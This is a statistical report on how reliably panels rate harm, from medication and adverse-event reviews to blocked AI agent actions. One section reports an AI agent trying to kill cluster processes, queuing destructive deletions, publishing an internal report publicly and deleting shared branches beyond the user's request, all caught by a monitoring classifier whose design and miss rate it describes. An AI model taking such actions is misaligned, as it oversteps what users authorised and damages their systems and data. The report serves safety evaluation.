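In some panels, each judge answers yes or no, and the hospital counts the answers instead of averaging scores. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, tested such votes with 30 American and Canadian physicians, who all judged the same 319 case reports. Each report described a poor outcome in a patient who had left one of 11 Ontario hospitals within the previous six months. The physicians rated the evidence that medical care had caused the outcome, from 1 (none) to 6 (virtually certain). A rating of 4 or more counted as a yes, meaning the physician judged the outcome to be an adverse event, or harm caused by care.

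The physicians were therefore judging causation rather than severity, and the cases were not limited to medication errors. Causation may be harder to judge. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, two teams, each with one physician and one pharmacist, reached a kappa of only 0.19 on how certain it was that a drug had caused the harm, but 0.85 on whether the harm was serious. Both figures presumably describe the 29 events that both teams found, so different cases are unlikely to explain the gap. Forster's results are a better guide to how panel voting works than to how well clinicians would agree about potential harm.

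The physicians said yes in 39.7% of their 9,570 ratings, but one said yes to 7% of the cases and another to 68%. The highest number of yes votes for any case was 28 of 30, and seven cases got none. Across all pairs of physicians, the median kappa was 0.26, with a range from −0.07 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.62. Country, years since graduation, experience of reviewing and past involvement in lawsuits did not predict how a physician rated, although with 30 people only a strong effect would have shown up.

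Earlier studies of adverse events had reported much better agreement. Forster and colleagues suspect that those researchers had recruited reviewers who already thought alike. The reviewers in Forster's study received standard training but worked in different places and never conferred.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Nobody knows which outcomes care really caused, so each physician's accuracy can't be measured directly. Latent class analysis is a statistical method that assumes every case belongs to one of two hidden groups, events and non-events, and looks for the accuracy figures that best explain the pattern of votes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true events that get a yes from the judge, and specificity is the share of non-events that get a no. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are events.

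The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at each case's probability of being an event, such as its share of yes votes.
2. Use those probabilities as weights to work out the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use the new figures to recalculate each case's probability.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Estimating the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity requires at least three judges. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, and since the frequencies must add up to 100%, they supply seven independent numbers. This matches the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence). Two judges supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

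The 30 physicians' estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, and their estimated specificities from 0.50 to 0.98. The physician with a sensitivity of 0.06 had a specificity of 0.92, and so said yes to 6% of the events and 8% of the non-events. A yes from this physician was, if anything, weak evidence that care had not caused the outcome.

The other physicians' votes also differed greatly in how informative they were. One physician said yes to 35% of events and under 2% of non-events, so a yes was about 21 times as likely for an event. Another said yes to 91% of events but also to 49% of non-events, so a yes was less than twice as likely for an event. A simple count of votes gives a yes from either physician the same weight.

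Like G, these accuracy figures can't reveal mistakes that most judges share, because the votes are the only evidence of the truth. Forster and colleagues suggest testing physicians on a training set and choosing the accurate ones. Unless the training set includes cases with known answers, this would mostly select physicians who agree with the majority.

### How many yes votes are enough?

Once the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case is an event after n judges have all said yes:

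probability = prevalence × sensitivityⁿ / [prevalence × sensitivityⁿ + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)ⁿ]

Forster and colleagues estimated that an average reviewer had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, and that about 46% of the cases were events. (Their abstract gives 47.6%, which makes almost no difference.) With two yes votes out of two:

0.46 × 0.64² / (0.46 × 0.64² + 0.54 × 0.17²) = 0.188 / 0.204 = 0.92

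With three yes votes out of three, the probability is 0.98. According to a note in the paper, two reviewers can provide at most 75% certainty, but 75% is only one of the thresholds the researchers tested. Two yes votes give a probability well above 75% and just below the next threshold, 95%.

A prevalence of 46% is unusually high. Panels in the Brazilian and Malaysian studies rated 8.4% and 2.3% of errors as severe, so a hospital assessing which of its errors would have done serious harm might expect a figure nearer 5%. The table shows how informative the same judges' votes would be at that prevalence.

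| Yes votes | Probability of an event at 46% prevalence | Probability of an event at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 76% | 17% |
| 2 of 2 | 92% | 43% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% | 24% |
| 3 of 3 | 98% | 74% |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 55% |

When harm occurs in 5% of cases, even a unanimous yes from a panel of three is wrong about a quarter of the time. Five yes votes out of five would be needed for the probability of harm to exceed 95%. A hospital that copies a voting rule from a study without checking how common harm was in that study could be far too confident in its verdicts.

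Requiring unanimity also misses most true events, because all three judges say yes to only 26% of them (0.64³). A rule that accepts two votes out of three catches 70%, but wrongly flags 8% of non-events instead of 0.5%. At 5% prevalence, about two thirds of the cases it flags would be false alarms.

By the same arithmetic, counts of rare harm come out too high. If 5% of cases are events, an average single judge from Forster's study would say yes to 19% of all cases, nearly four times the true figure. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007) had already found, in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, that relying on one reviewer tends to overstate how often errors occur.

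Research on hospital deaths shows how large the correction can be. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) analysed reviews of 191 British and 111 American deaths. Reviewers called the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of reviews in each country. But the reliability of a single review was only 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in America, so most of the variation in the ratings was noise, and a very high rating was often partly due to who happened to review the case. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for this, the share of deaths that an average reviewer would call probably or definitely preventable fell below 1%.

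When harm is rare, a yes can still be informative if judges seldom give one wrongly. In Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100 for preventability. Latent class analysis put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group. When a rating above 50 was counted as a yes, a physician had a sensitivity of only 25% but a specificity of 99.4%, and a single yes was right 79% of the time.

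The 79% is uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 54.6% to 99.7%. At the lower end, with the same sensitivity, a yes would be right about 5% of the time. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that estimates of prevalence and sensitivity can be very unreliable when the condition is rare and the sample small, as is the case in a hospital with few serious errors.

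### When judges make the same mistakes

Like the formulas for averaged scores, the calculation above assumes that judges err independently. This means that among cases that are events, and among cases that are not, one judge's vote does not help predict another's.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) explains why this often fails for medical tests. Severe disease is easier to detect, so the tests tend to catch the same severe cases and miss the same mild ones. Case reports probably work the same way. Some make it obvious that care was to blame, and others contain a detail that misleads most readers.

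Forster's results suggest that this happened. If the 30 physicians had erred independently, the chance that all of them would answer no for a given non-event would be the product of their specificities, about 0.0018. With roughly 171 non-events, the expected number of such cases is 0.3, but there were seven. Some outcomes evidently had so little to do with care that almost nobody could get them wrong, so the physicians' mistakes were concentrated in the other cases.

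The effect on a unanimous verdict can be large. Suppose that one non-event in ten is misleading, and each judge says yes to it with a probability of 0.8. For the other nine, the probability is 0.1. Average specificity is still 0.83 (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 false alarms), so nothing looks different when the judges are assessed one at a time. But the chance that three judges all say yes to a non-event rises from 0.005 to 0.052. If votes on true events behave as before, three yes votes out of three now give these probabilities:

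| Prevalence | Independent mistakes | Some misleading cases |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 98% | 81% |
| 5% | 74% | 21% |

Shared mistakes also distort the accuracy figures that go into the formula. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which applies latent class analysis to a genetic test, warns that if errors are positively correlated across all the tests, the analysis will overstate both sensitivity and specificity. The 0.64 and 0.83 for Forster's average physician are therefore probably somewhat too high.

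Standard statistical checks are poor at detecting shared mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which shared mistakes about people who had the disease. Analysing all four as independent typically overstated the sensitivity of the two linked tests by about 9 percentage points and understated the prevalence. One common check, a plot of leftover correlations, flagged the linked pair in only 12% of the data sets and flagged the other two tests, which were independent, in 65%. A hospital is better off assuming that its judges share some mistakes and treating a calculated 98% as an upper limit.

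### Kappa when harm is rare

McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, had general practitioners (GPs) review the medical records of 7,147 prisoners. They found 247 cases of avoidable harm, equivalent to 3.5% of the records. In 3,447 cases judged by two GPs, the GPs agreed 92.9% of the time about whether there had been avoidable harm, with a kappa of 0.12.

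Both numbers are correct. Nearly every answer was no, so the GPs would have agreed about 91.9% of the time by chance, as calculated from the published figures. Their actual agreement was one percentage point higher, out of a possible 8.1.

The 0.12 reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula. If both GPs reported avoidable harm equally often, the figures imply that both reported it in about 23 cases and only one did in about 245. When one GP reported it, the other did too about one time in six. The 92.9% agreement consists almost entirely of cases in which neither GP reported any.

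McFadzean and colleagues also compared the GPs' verdicts with those of the study team in 335 cases. Agreement was much lower, at 69.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The GPs had often reported harm where the team saw only substandard care. Reports of harm were presumably much more common in this set, which would lower the agreement expected by chance and allow a higher kappa.

The same effect appears when the judges are held constant, with the average sensitivity (0.64) and specificity (0.83) of Forster's physicians. At a prevalence of 46%, two such physicians who erred independently would agree on 63% of cases, with a kappa of 0.23. At a prevalence of 5%, they would agree on 71%, but kappa would drop to 0.07. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless harm was about equally common in both. The rarity of harm can't explain the low kappa among the 30 physicians, since they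 said yes about 40% of the time.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that kappa makes journal reviewers look less consistent than they are, and recommends alternatives such as Gwet's statistic. For the two prison GPs, Gwet's statistic would be about 0.92, which suggests excellent agreement, even though when one GP found harm, the other agreed only one time in six.

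The Dutch study *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reports agreement on yes and agreement on no separately, which is more informative than kappa alone. Its two teams had a kappa of 0.24, with 79% agreement that a drug had harmed the patient and 44% agreement that none had. Harm was common, and the teams had trouble agreeing that no harm had occurred. The prison GPs had the opposite problem, but the two low kappas alone would not show this difference.

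### Does discussion make a verdict more reliable?

Many panels discuss their disagreements. The developers of the Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC), a scale that draws on earlier tools, recommend a panel of at least three people from several professions, who reach a majority consensus through discussion led by a chair. Discussion seems sensible because one member may have noticed something the others missed.

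The best evidence on whether discussion improves reliability comes from an experiment with 13 physicians. They reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious complications, such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium, and rated how far the patient's care had caused the complication. They first rated a record alone, then discussed it in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again. Because different pairs reviewed the same records, the researchers could compare the ratings of physicians who had talked to each other with those of physicians who had not.

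| Reliability of ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the complication, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause of the complication, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion mostly led each pair to settle on its own view of the case. Separate pairs barely moved towards each other, although they should have done so if discussion had moved the physicians towards the right answer.

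A hospital would use the pair's joint verdict, and the table allows a rough estimate of how reliable that was. If each rating has a variance of 1, the mean of two ratings has a variance of (1 + within-pair reliability) / 2. The part that other pairs would reproduce is the between-pair reliability. So, for the cause of the complication:

before discussion: 0.36 / [(1 + 0.46) / 2] = 0.49

after discussion: 0.40 / [(1 + 0.71) / 2] = 0.47

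By this estimate, discussion did not make the pair's average more reliable. But someone who had only the within-pair figure of 0.71 would get 0.83 for two judges from the Spearman–Brown formula, and conclude that the pair had passed the usual threshold of 0.8.

Other researchers have found much the same. *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (2010) reports results from the Dutch national study of adverse events, which assigned two physicians to each record and used a consensus procedure for disagreements. In studies of academic peer review, discussion has raised agreement within each group of reviewers but often lowered it between groups that discussed the same submission separately, according to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*.

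Part of the reason may be that people adjust to one another's scores even when those scores carry no information. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* describes an experiment in which reviewers saw made-up scores from colleagues who did not exist. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time, lowering 64% of the high scores but raising only 24% of the low ones. If a severity panel behaved like this, discussion would lower its scores for the worst errors in particular. Clinicians might instead raise scores more readily than they lower them, but in either case discussion could change how many errors count as serious.

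*Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* provides evidence in favor of discussion. Its raters, who were classifying the content of research papers, agreed 45% of the time before they talked and 88% afterwards. The researchers attribute the gain to corrected mistakes and misreadings, and report that real disagreements survived. This is plausible for questions that the text can settle, and a judge who has read 5 mg as 50 mg should be told. But the rise in agreement was among people who had talked to one another, and the experiment with physicians showed that such a rise can mean little. Rereading a case also cannot settle whether a patient would have bled if no one had caught the error in time.

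A panel can correct misreadings and still keep independent scores. Each judge scores every case alone and submits the scores. The chair then raises only the cases whose scores vary widely, the judges check the facts, and any judge can enter a second score, which the hospital keeps alongside the first. This adds little work, because the judges have to read the cases before the meeting anyway.

The hospital needs the original scores to estimate the variance components and each judge's stringency, and so to determine how large its panel should be. Scores given after a discussion would understate Vr. Comparing the original scores with the later ones also shows which judges changed their scores. If the junior nurse's second scores always match the senior physician's original ones, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members.

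Separate votes also show which cases were disputed. The minutes of a consensus meeting may record a plain "yes" whether the judges split three to two or agreed five to none, though by the formula above these results deserve very different confidence. *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* recommends recording the proportion of judges who said yes, or a probability, so that readers can see how difficult the case was.

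Working separately also helps a panel notice more. In the Dutch study of older patients, a physician and a pharmacist each reviewed every chart alone before they met. Of the 118 adverse drug events they finally agreed on, the physician had spotted 32 that the pharmacist missed, and the pharmacist had spotted 28 that the physician missed. They could decide together what to make of those 60 events because each had first read the charts alone.

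## What has been measured about judging AI agents' actions

Reviewers of AI agents also have to judge harm that never happened. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two actions by its model Claude that an automatic check stopped before they ran. During a long work session at the company, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

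Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check built into the company's programming agent. Low-risk steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review. A second model examines everything else, first making a quick yes-or-no decision and then taking a slower look at anything it would block. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. The agent looks for a safer alternative after a block, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row.

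### Compared with an intercepted medication error

A blocked action, like an overdose that a pharmacist catches in time, has no outcome to check. But its severity depends more on context than an overdose's does. A pharmacist who reads about a double dose of warfarin knows roughly what the drug does in most adults, whereas a delete command has no typical effect. Commands that look the same may delete an unimportant scratch file or a company's customer database. Agents themselves make this error, and Anthropic describes "honest mistakes" in which an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy. A judge would need to know whether the resource was shared or a test copy, and whether a backup existed.

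The severity of an agent's action also depends on what the user authorized. A deletion that the user wanted may do no harm, whereas an overdose hurts a patient just as much if the patient asked for it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

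Authorization is hard to judge. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and the classifier let 17% through (95% range, about 9% to 30%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as covered by the user's consent. Human judges have to answer the same question and may well make the same mistake.

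The rule about consent can change the results even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phones at moments when the next tap could do harm. They scored the same 200 outputs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under a strict rule about asking the user and then under a looser one. The share of actions scored as unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. A looser rule should make fewer actions unsafe, so the rise presumably comes from outputs in which the agent stopped to ask when it no longer had to, and which were then counted as unsafe, an odd use of the word. A panel would need to settle such rules before scoring.

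Engineers can sometimes run an agent's blocked command on a copy of the system to see which files it would have deleted, whereas clinicians cannot test what an intercepted overdose would have done to a patient. People would still have to judge how much the loss of those files mattered.

### Anthropic's severity scores

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of the automatic check with manual approval, in which the user clicks to allow each action. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the action and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm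 to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic gave no figure for agreement between the model and human reviewers or between different models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of each percentage is grading error. If the model catches every serious case but wrongly scores 2% of harmless sessions at 7 or more, the true rates are about 4.4% and 0.4%, and the manual rate is eleven times the automatic one instead of 2.6 times. If it raises no false alarms but misses half of the serious cases, the true rates are 12.6% and 4.8%. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size,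 because errors that affect both groups equally can't reverse it.

Errors that affect one group more than the other are a bigger worry. In a manually approved session, the user has often clicked "approve" on the action being graded. The grading model presumably didn't count most of these clicks as requests for the action, which is reasonable, since users approve 97% of prompts, many of them probably by reflex. But a grader that counted more clicks as requests would lower the 6.3% and barely change the 2.4%.

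The choice of sessions could also matter. If a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, the automatic group will contain many sessions in which nothing harmful ran. Anthropic doesn't describe what triggers a flag. It also doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

Another model might have used the scale differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a generalizability study of AI models that scored school essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below. That 219-point spread would be 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, enough to move many sessions across a cut-off at 7. Differences in stringency between models made up 16.7% of the total variance, twice their share in the example components. Essay marking is a different task, and models' scores may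 be closer together when they rate harm, but Anthropic's figures are not enough to check this.

Anthropic also tested human judgment by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. We can infer little about panels from this, because the testers were busy with other work and didn't know the study was testing their response to the command, whereas a panel judge sits down to assess harm. But testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so tired judges may also miss things in a long list of cases.

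### How often people agree

Several teams have measured agreement between people who judged what an agent did.

Tang's team asked two experts who run mobile products to independently label a sample of outputs from eight phone agents as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a whole computer. Three annotators reviewed runs that a model had flagged as harmful and decided by majority whether each was a genuine case of unintended harm. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) reported an audit in which two annotators judged office tasks, such as booking a spa session for a client, without knowing which versions were dangerous.

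Three other teams asked simpler questions or used a short scale. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had pairs of annotators label whole runs as safe or unsafe. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) had trained experts mark the harmful steps within a task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) had people score the risk of an agent's actions from 0 to 3.

| Study | Judges per case | Cases | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
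|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, representative outputs | 2 | 158 | Safe, unsafe or nothing useful | 86.1% | 0.78 |
| Tang and colleagues, borderline outputs | 2 | 40 | Same | 85.0% | 0.75 |
| Jones and colleagues | 3 | 166 | Genuine unintended harm? | 70.5% (all three) | 0.45 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 108 | Would it put someone at risk? | – | 0.90 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 108 | What should an assistant do? | – | 0.32 |
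| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 2 | 160 | Safe or unsafe | 80.0% | – |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Expert panel | – | Which steps are harmful? | – | 0.82 |
| *AgentBoundary* | 2 or more | 128 groups | Risk from 0 to 3 | 91.5% | – |

Most of these figures describe agreement on categories, in samples that the researchers selected for some purpose, so they are not direct estimates of how reliable a severity score is.

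The kappas of 0.78 and 0.75 probably overstate how well experts would agree about harm. The benchmark's automatic scoring put about 44% of outputs from the eight phone agents in the "nothing useful" category, and judging whether an output belongs there is largely a technical matter of whether the agent tapped the right thing. A panel for blocked actions would rarely see such cases. The experts also had the written rule on authorization in front of them. They agreed on 85.9% of all 198 outputs, with a 95% interval for kappa of 0.69 to 0.85. The interval for the borderline outputs alone is 0.57 to 0.91, so the small drop in kappa from 0.78 to 0.75 doesn't show that hard cases are nearly as easy to judge as ordinary ones.

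The study by Jones and colleagues is closer to what a panel would face, because its annotators also saw only runs that an automatic system had picked out. Any two annotators agreed on about 80% of runs, compared with about 64% expected by chance. All three agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a behaviour had happened, but 81.2% of the time on whether it was harmful, the question they disagreed on most. By majority vote, they rejected 34 of the 166 runs as false alarms.

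A model assigned a severity level to each run, and the annotators' verdicts give those levels some indirect support. Annotators rejected 11% of the runs the model had rated high or critical (5 of 44) and 31% of those it had rated low or minimal (13 of 42). This suggests that people and the model broadly agree about which harms are serious, but it doesn't show whether two people would choose the same level. Annotators also assigned severity labels to the unsafe runs used for a later set of tests, but Jones and colleagues don't report how often they agreed on those labels.

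At the other extreme, the kappa of 0.90 comes from tasks written to have a clear answer. Zhou and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a nearly identical safe one. In one dangerous task, the spa session is a hot tub at 40 °C for a client who is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. In the safe version, the water is at 32 °C. A judge who knows the temperature and the advice can easily tell the two apart. The annotators agreed much less about what a careful assistant should do next, mainly because one would refuse where the other would stop and ask.

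The two annotators also judged single pages from the same tasks, and one of them answered "unsure" for 20 of the 72 pages that appeared only in dangerous versions. One such page showed a musical card with a coin-cell battery, which a toddler might swallow, but didn't give the recipient's age. When they saw the whole task, the two annotators together were unsure in only 4 of 216 judgments. A panel that received a blocked command without the conversation that led to it would probably also be unsure more often. Judges who aren't allowed to answer "unsure" would have to guess the missing facts, and their guesses would differ.

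*AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped four samples because the context was ambiguous and there was no clear user request, and four more because several labels were defensible. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but a company can't discard a real blocked action because the user's request was vague.

*AgentBoundary* comes closest to a severity score, but much of its 91.5% agreement could be due to chance. If nine labels in ten were 0 and the rest were 3 (an invented split), chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.53. The disagreements were also large. Counting scores one level apart as agreement raised the figure only to 91.7%, so nearly all the annotators who differed were at least two levels apart on a four-level scale. Perhaps one had noticed a danger that the other missed. The 80.0% agreement in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* is also hard to interpret, because kappa would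 be 0.60 if half the labels were "unsafe" and 0.38 if a fifth were.

Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs for *ATBench* (2026), and their labels for the kind of real-world harm matched the benchmark's final label 84.7% of the time on average. Agreement on the type of harm is separate from agreement on its severity, since two people who agree that an action would leak data can still disagree about whether to score the leak 3 or 8.

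### Physicians who rated possible actions

The largest set of harm ratings in this area comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of the medical advice that AI models give to doctors. It lists 4,249 things a doctor might do across 100 cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated each one, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

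The scale ran from 1 to 9. Scores of 7 to 9 meant that the doctor should take the action, and scores of 1 to 3 meant that the doctor should not. Scores farther from the middle meant that a wrong choice could do more harm, with 3 and 7 indicating mild harm, 2 and 8 moderate, and 1 and 9 severe.

The physicians' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. This is good evidence that they agreed on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on severity. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though one physician expects mild harm, one moderate and one severe. Wu and colleagues also report perfect or near-perfect agreement on 84% of options, where at least two scores were identical and the third was at most one point away. With near-perfect agreement, one physician may still have chosen "severe" and the others "moderate".

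They dealt with this by counting harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowering it by one level. The rule prevents one judge who overestimates harm from filling the top category, but like any unanimity requirement, it misses some truly severe cases. Even if each physician independently recognised 80% of the truly severe options, about half of those options would be lowered to moderate. A company that adopted the rule would have a short, fairly trustworthy list of its worst blocked actions, but would undercount them.

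Wu and colleagues also counted harm from omissions. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases. Blocking an agent can also cause this kind of harm, for example if the agent was about to repair a failing server. A severity score for the blocked action doesn't include the harm from blocking it, so the score alone can't show whether the block was a good decision.

### The missing variance components

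No published study appears to have estimated variance components for the harm an agent's actions would have done. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a survey of how researchers report agreement in agent evaluations, gives as its best example a project with a kappa of 0.83 across 812 tasks. That project's reviewers checked the quality of the benchmark's tasks, not what an agent had done.

The nearest figures for severity come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies to people with mental health problems. For the severity of potential harm, the coefficient equivalent to phi was 0.19 for one psychiatrist and 0.41 for the mean of three. With the example components, phi would be 0.50 and 0.75, respectively.

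Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was almost exactly zero, which suggests why these values are so low. Alpha penalises differences in stringency more heavily when there are few judges. If it treats the rating levels as evenly spaced, three judges produce an alpha of zero when Vj is three times Vc. Since Vc is about 19% of the total variance, Vj would be about 56% and Vr the remaining 26%. The single-judge reliability for ranking would then be 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.26), or about 0.42. On this reading, the psychiatrists agreed moderately well about which replies were worse and disagreed mostly about how bad the replies were in general. In the researchers' interviews, the psychiatrists also held different views about what a chatbot should do at all, which fits this reading. But an estimate of stringency from three people is very rough, and the psychiatrists were rating replies rather than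 actions.

Others have applied generalizability theory to AI systems, but not to measure the harm of single actions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a G of 0.60 for ratings of how well different models handle safety. G was low because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which restricted the range of scores.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports how reviewers scored the quality of an AI agent that conducts interviews. The two-week period in which an interview took place explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Two reviewers differed by 0.77 standard deviations on average, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across periods, so subtracting a fixed amount from the lenient reviewer's scores would have removed most of the difference but not all. If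 judges of harm behave similarly, a company that changes its reviewers could easily mistake the change for an improvement in its agent.

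## How many judges a panel for blocked agent actions needs

Without published variance components for blocked agent actions, a company sizing a panel has to reason by analogy from medication errors. The analogy could fail, since people who review agent actions may disagree more than clinicians do. The calculations below reuse the invented variance components from earlier (cases 6, judges 1, remainder 5), which a company should replace with its own.

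With those values, the number of judges needed depends mostly on what the scores are for. Four judges per action are enough to rank a list of actions. Deciding whether a single action was severe could take anywhere from one judge to sixteen, depending on how close the action is to the cut-off. For an average over hundreds of actions, one score per action is enough if the scoring is divided among a dozen or more judges.

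### Ranking a list

Engineers who can fix only a few problems this month will want to know which of last month's blocked actions were worst. If the same four judges score every action, G is 0.83. When two actions truly differ by 2 points, this panel puts them in the wrong order about one time in ten, compared with about one time in four for a single judge. If different panels of four score the two actions, the error rate rises to about one in eight, because one panel may be stricter than the other.

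A company could also show judges two actions and ask which would have done more harm. A judge's stringency then cancels out, since it affects both actions equally. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared this method with scoring, using AI models to judge other models' answers. When the judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, adding more questions could not raise a single judge's reliability above a limit of 0.60 to 0.79, depending on the question set. When they chose between two answers, the limit was 0.986.

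Choosing between answers is also biased by their order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair should appear in both orders. Anand ranked whole AI systems by their results on many questions, and the gain may be smaller for single actions. Comparisons also give only an order, so they can't show whether even the worst action was serious.

### Deciding whether one action was severe

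Suppose a company calls an action severe if it scores 7 or more, the cut-off used in Anthropic's headline figures. One blocked action has a true score of 3, the average that an unlimited pool of similar judges would give it. A single judge's score has a standard error of 2.45 points, so the cut-off is 1.63 standard errors above the true score. If scores follow a bell curve, one judge will wrongly call the action severe about 5% of the time. The average of four judges' scores has a standard error of 1.22 points, which puts the cut-off 3.27 standard errors above the true score and reduces the chance of this mistake to about 0.05%.

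The improvement is much smaller for actions closer to the cut-off.

| True score | Wrong verdict, one judge | Two judges | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 21% | 12% | 5% |
| 6 | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| 8 | 34% | 28% | 21% |

Each time the distance to the cut-off halves, the company needs four times as many judges for the same accuracy. To keep wrong verdicts at about 5%, it needs one judge for an action 4 points from the cut-off, four judges at 2 points and 16 at 1 point. It cannot afford enough judges to decide reliably on an action with a true score of 6.8.

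The 0.05% is the least reliable figure in the table. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve far into the tail, but real scores stop at 0 and 10 and occasionally come from a misreading.

Brennan describes how examiners can handle borderline results by setting a minimum passing score above the standard and a maximum failing score below it. For 95% confidence with four judges, a company would call an action severe only if its mean was above 9.4, call it not severe only if its mean was below 4.6, and leave anything in between undecided. With 16 judges, the undecided band would shrink to 5.8 to 8.2. A company that finds these bands too wide can use a single cut-off at 7, but it should expect many verdicts near 7 to be wrong.

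### Counting the harms a safeguard prevented

A 5% error rate that may be tolerable for scoring one action can make the count of severe actions badly wrong when most actions are minor. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 blocked actions have a true score of 3 and the other 20 have a true score of 8. The correct count of severe actions is then 20.

| Judges per action | Minor actions called severe | Severe actions called severe | Total reported |
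|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 |

With one judge per action, the company would report that its safeguard had prevented 63 severe harms, more than three times the true number of 20, and about 50 of the 63 would be minor actions. With two judges it would report 25, but ten of those would not be severe. The two-judge total is close to 20 only because the number of severe actions missed nearly offsets the number wrongly counted as severe. With four judges the company would report slightly too few.

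If one person scores the whole list, the count also depends heavily on how strict that person is. A judge one point stricter than average would wrongly call about 88 of the minor actions severe, and a judge one point more lenient than average would wrongly call about 12 severe.

G would be a poor guide to panel size here. Because nearly all the actions are equally minor, Vc in this list is only 0.49, and G for four judges is 0.28. A company that required a G of 0.8 would reject a panel whose count was fairly close to the truth.

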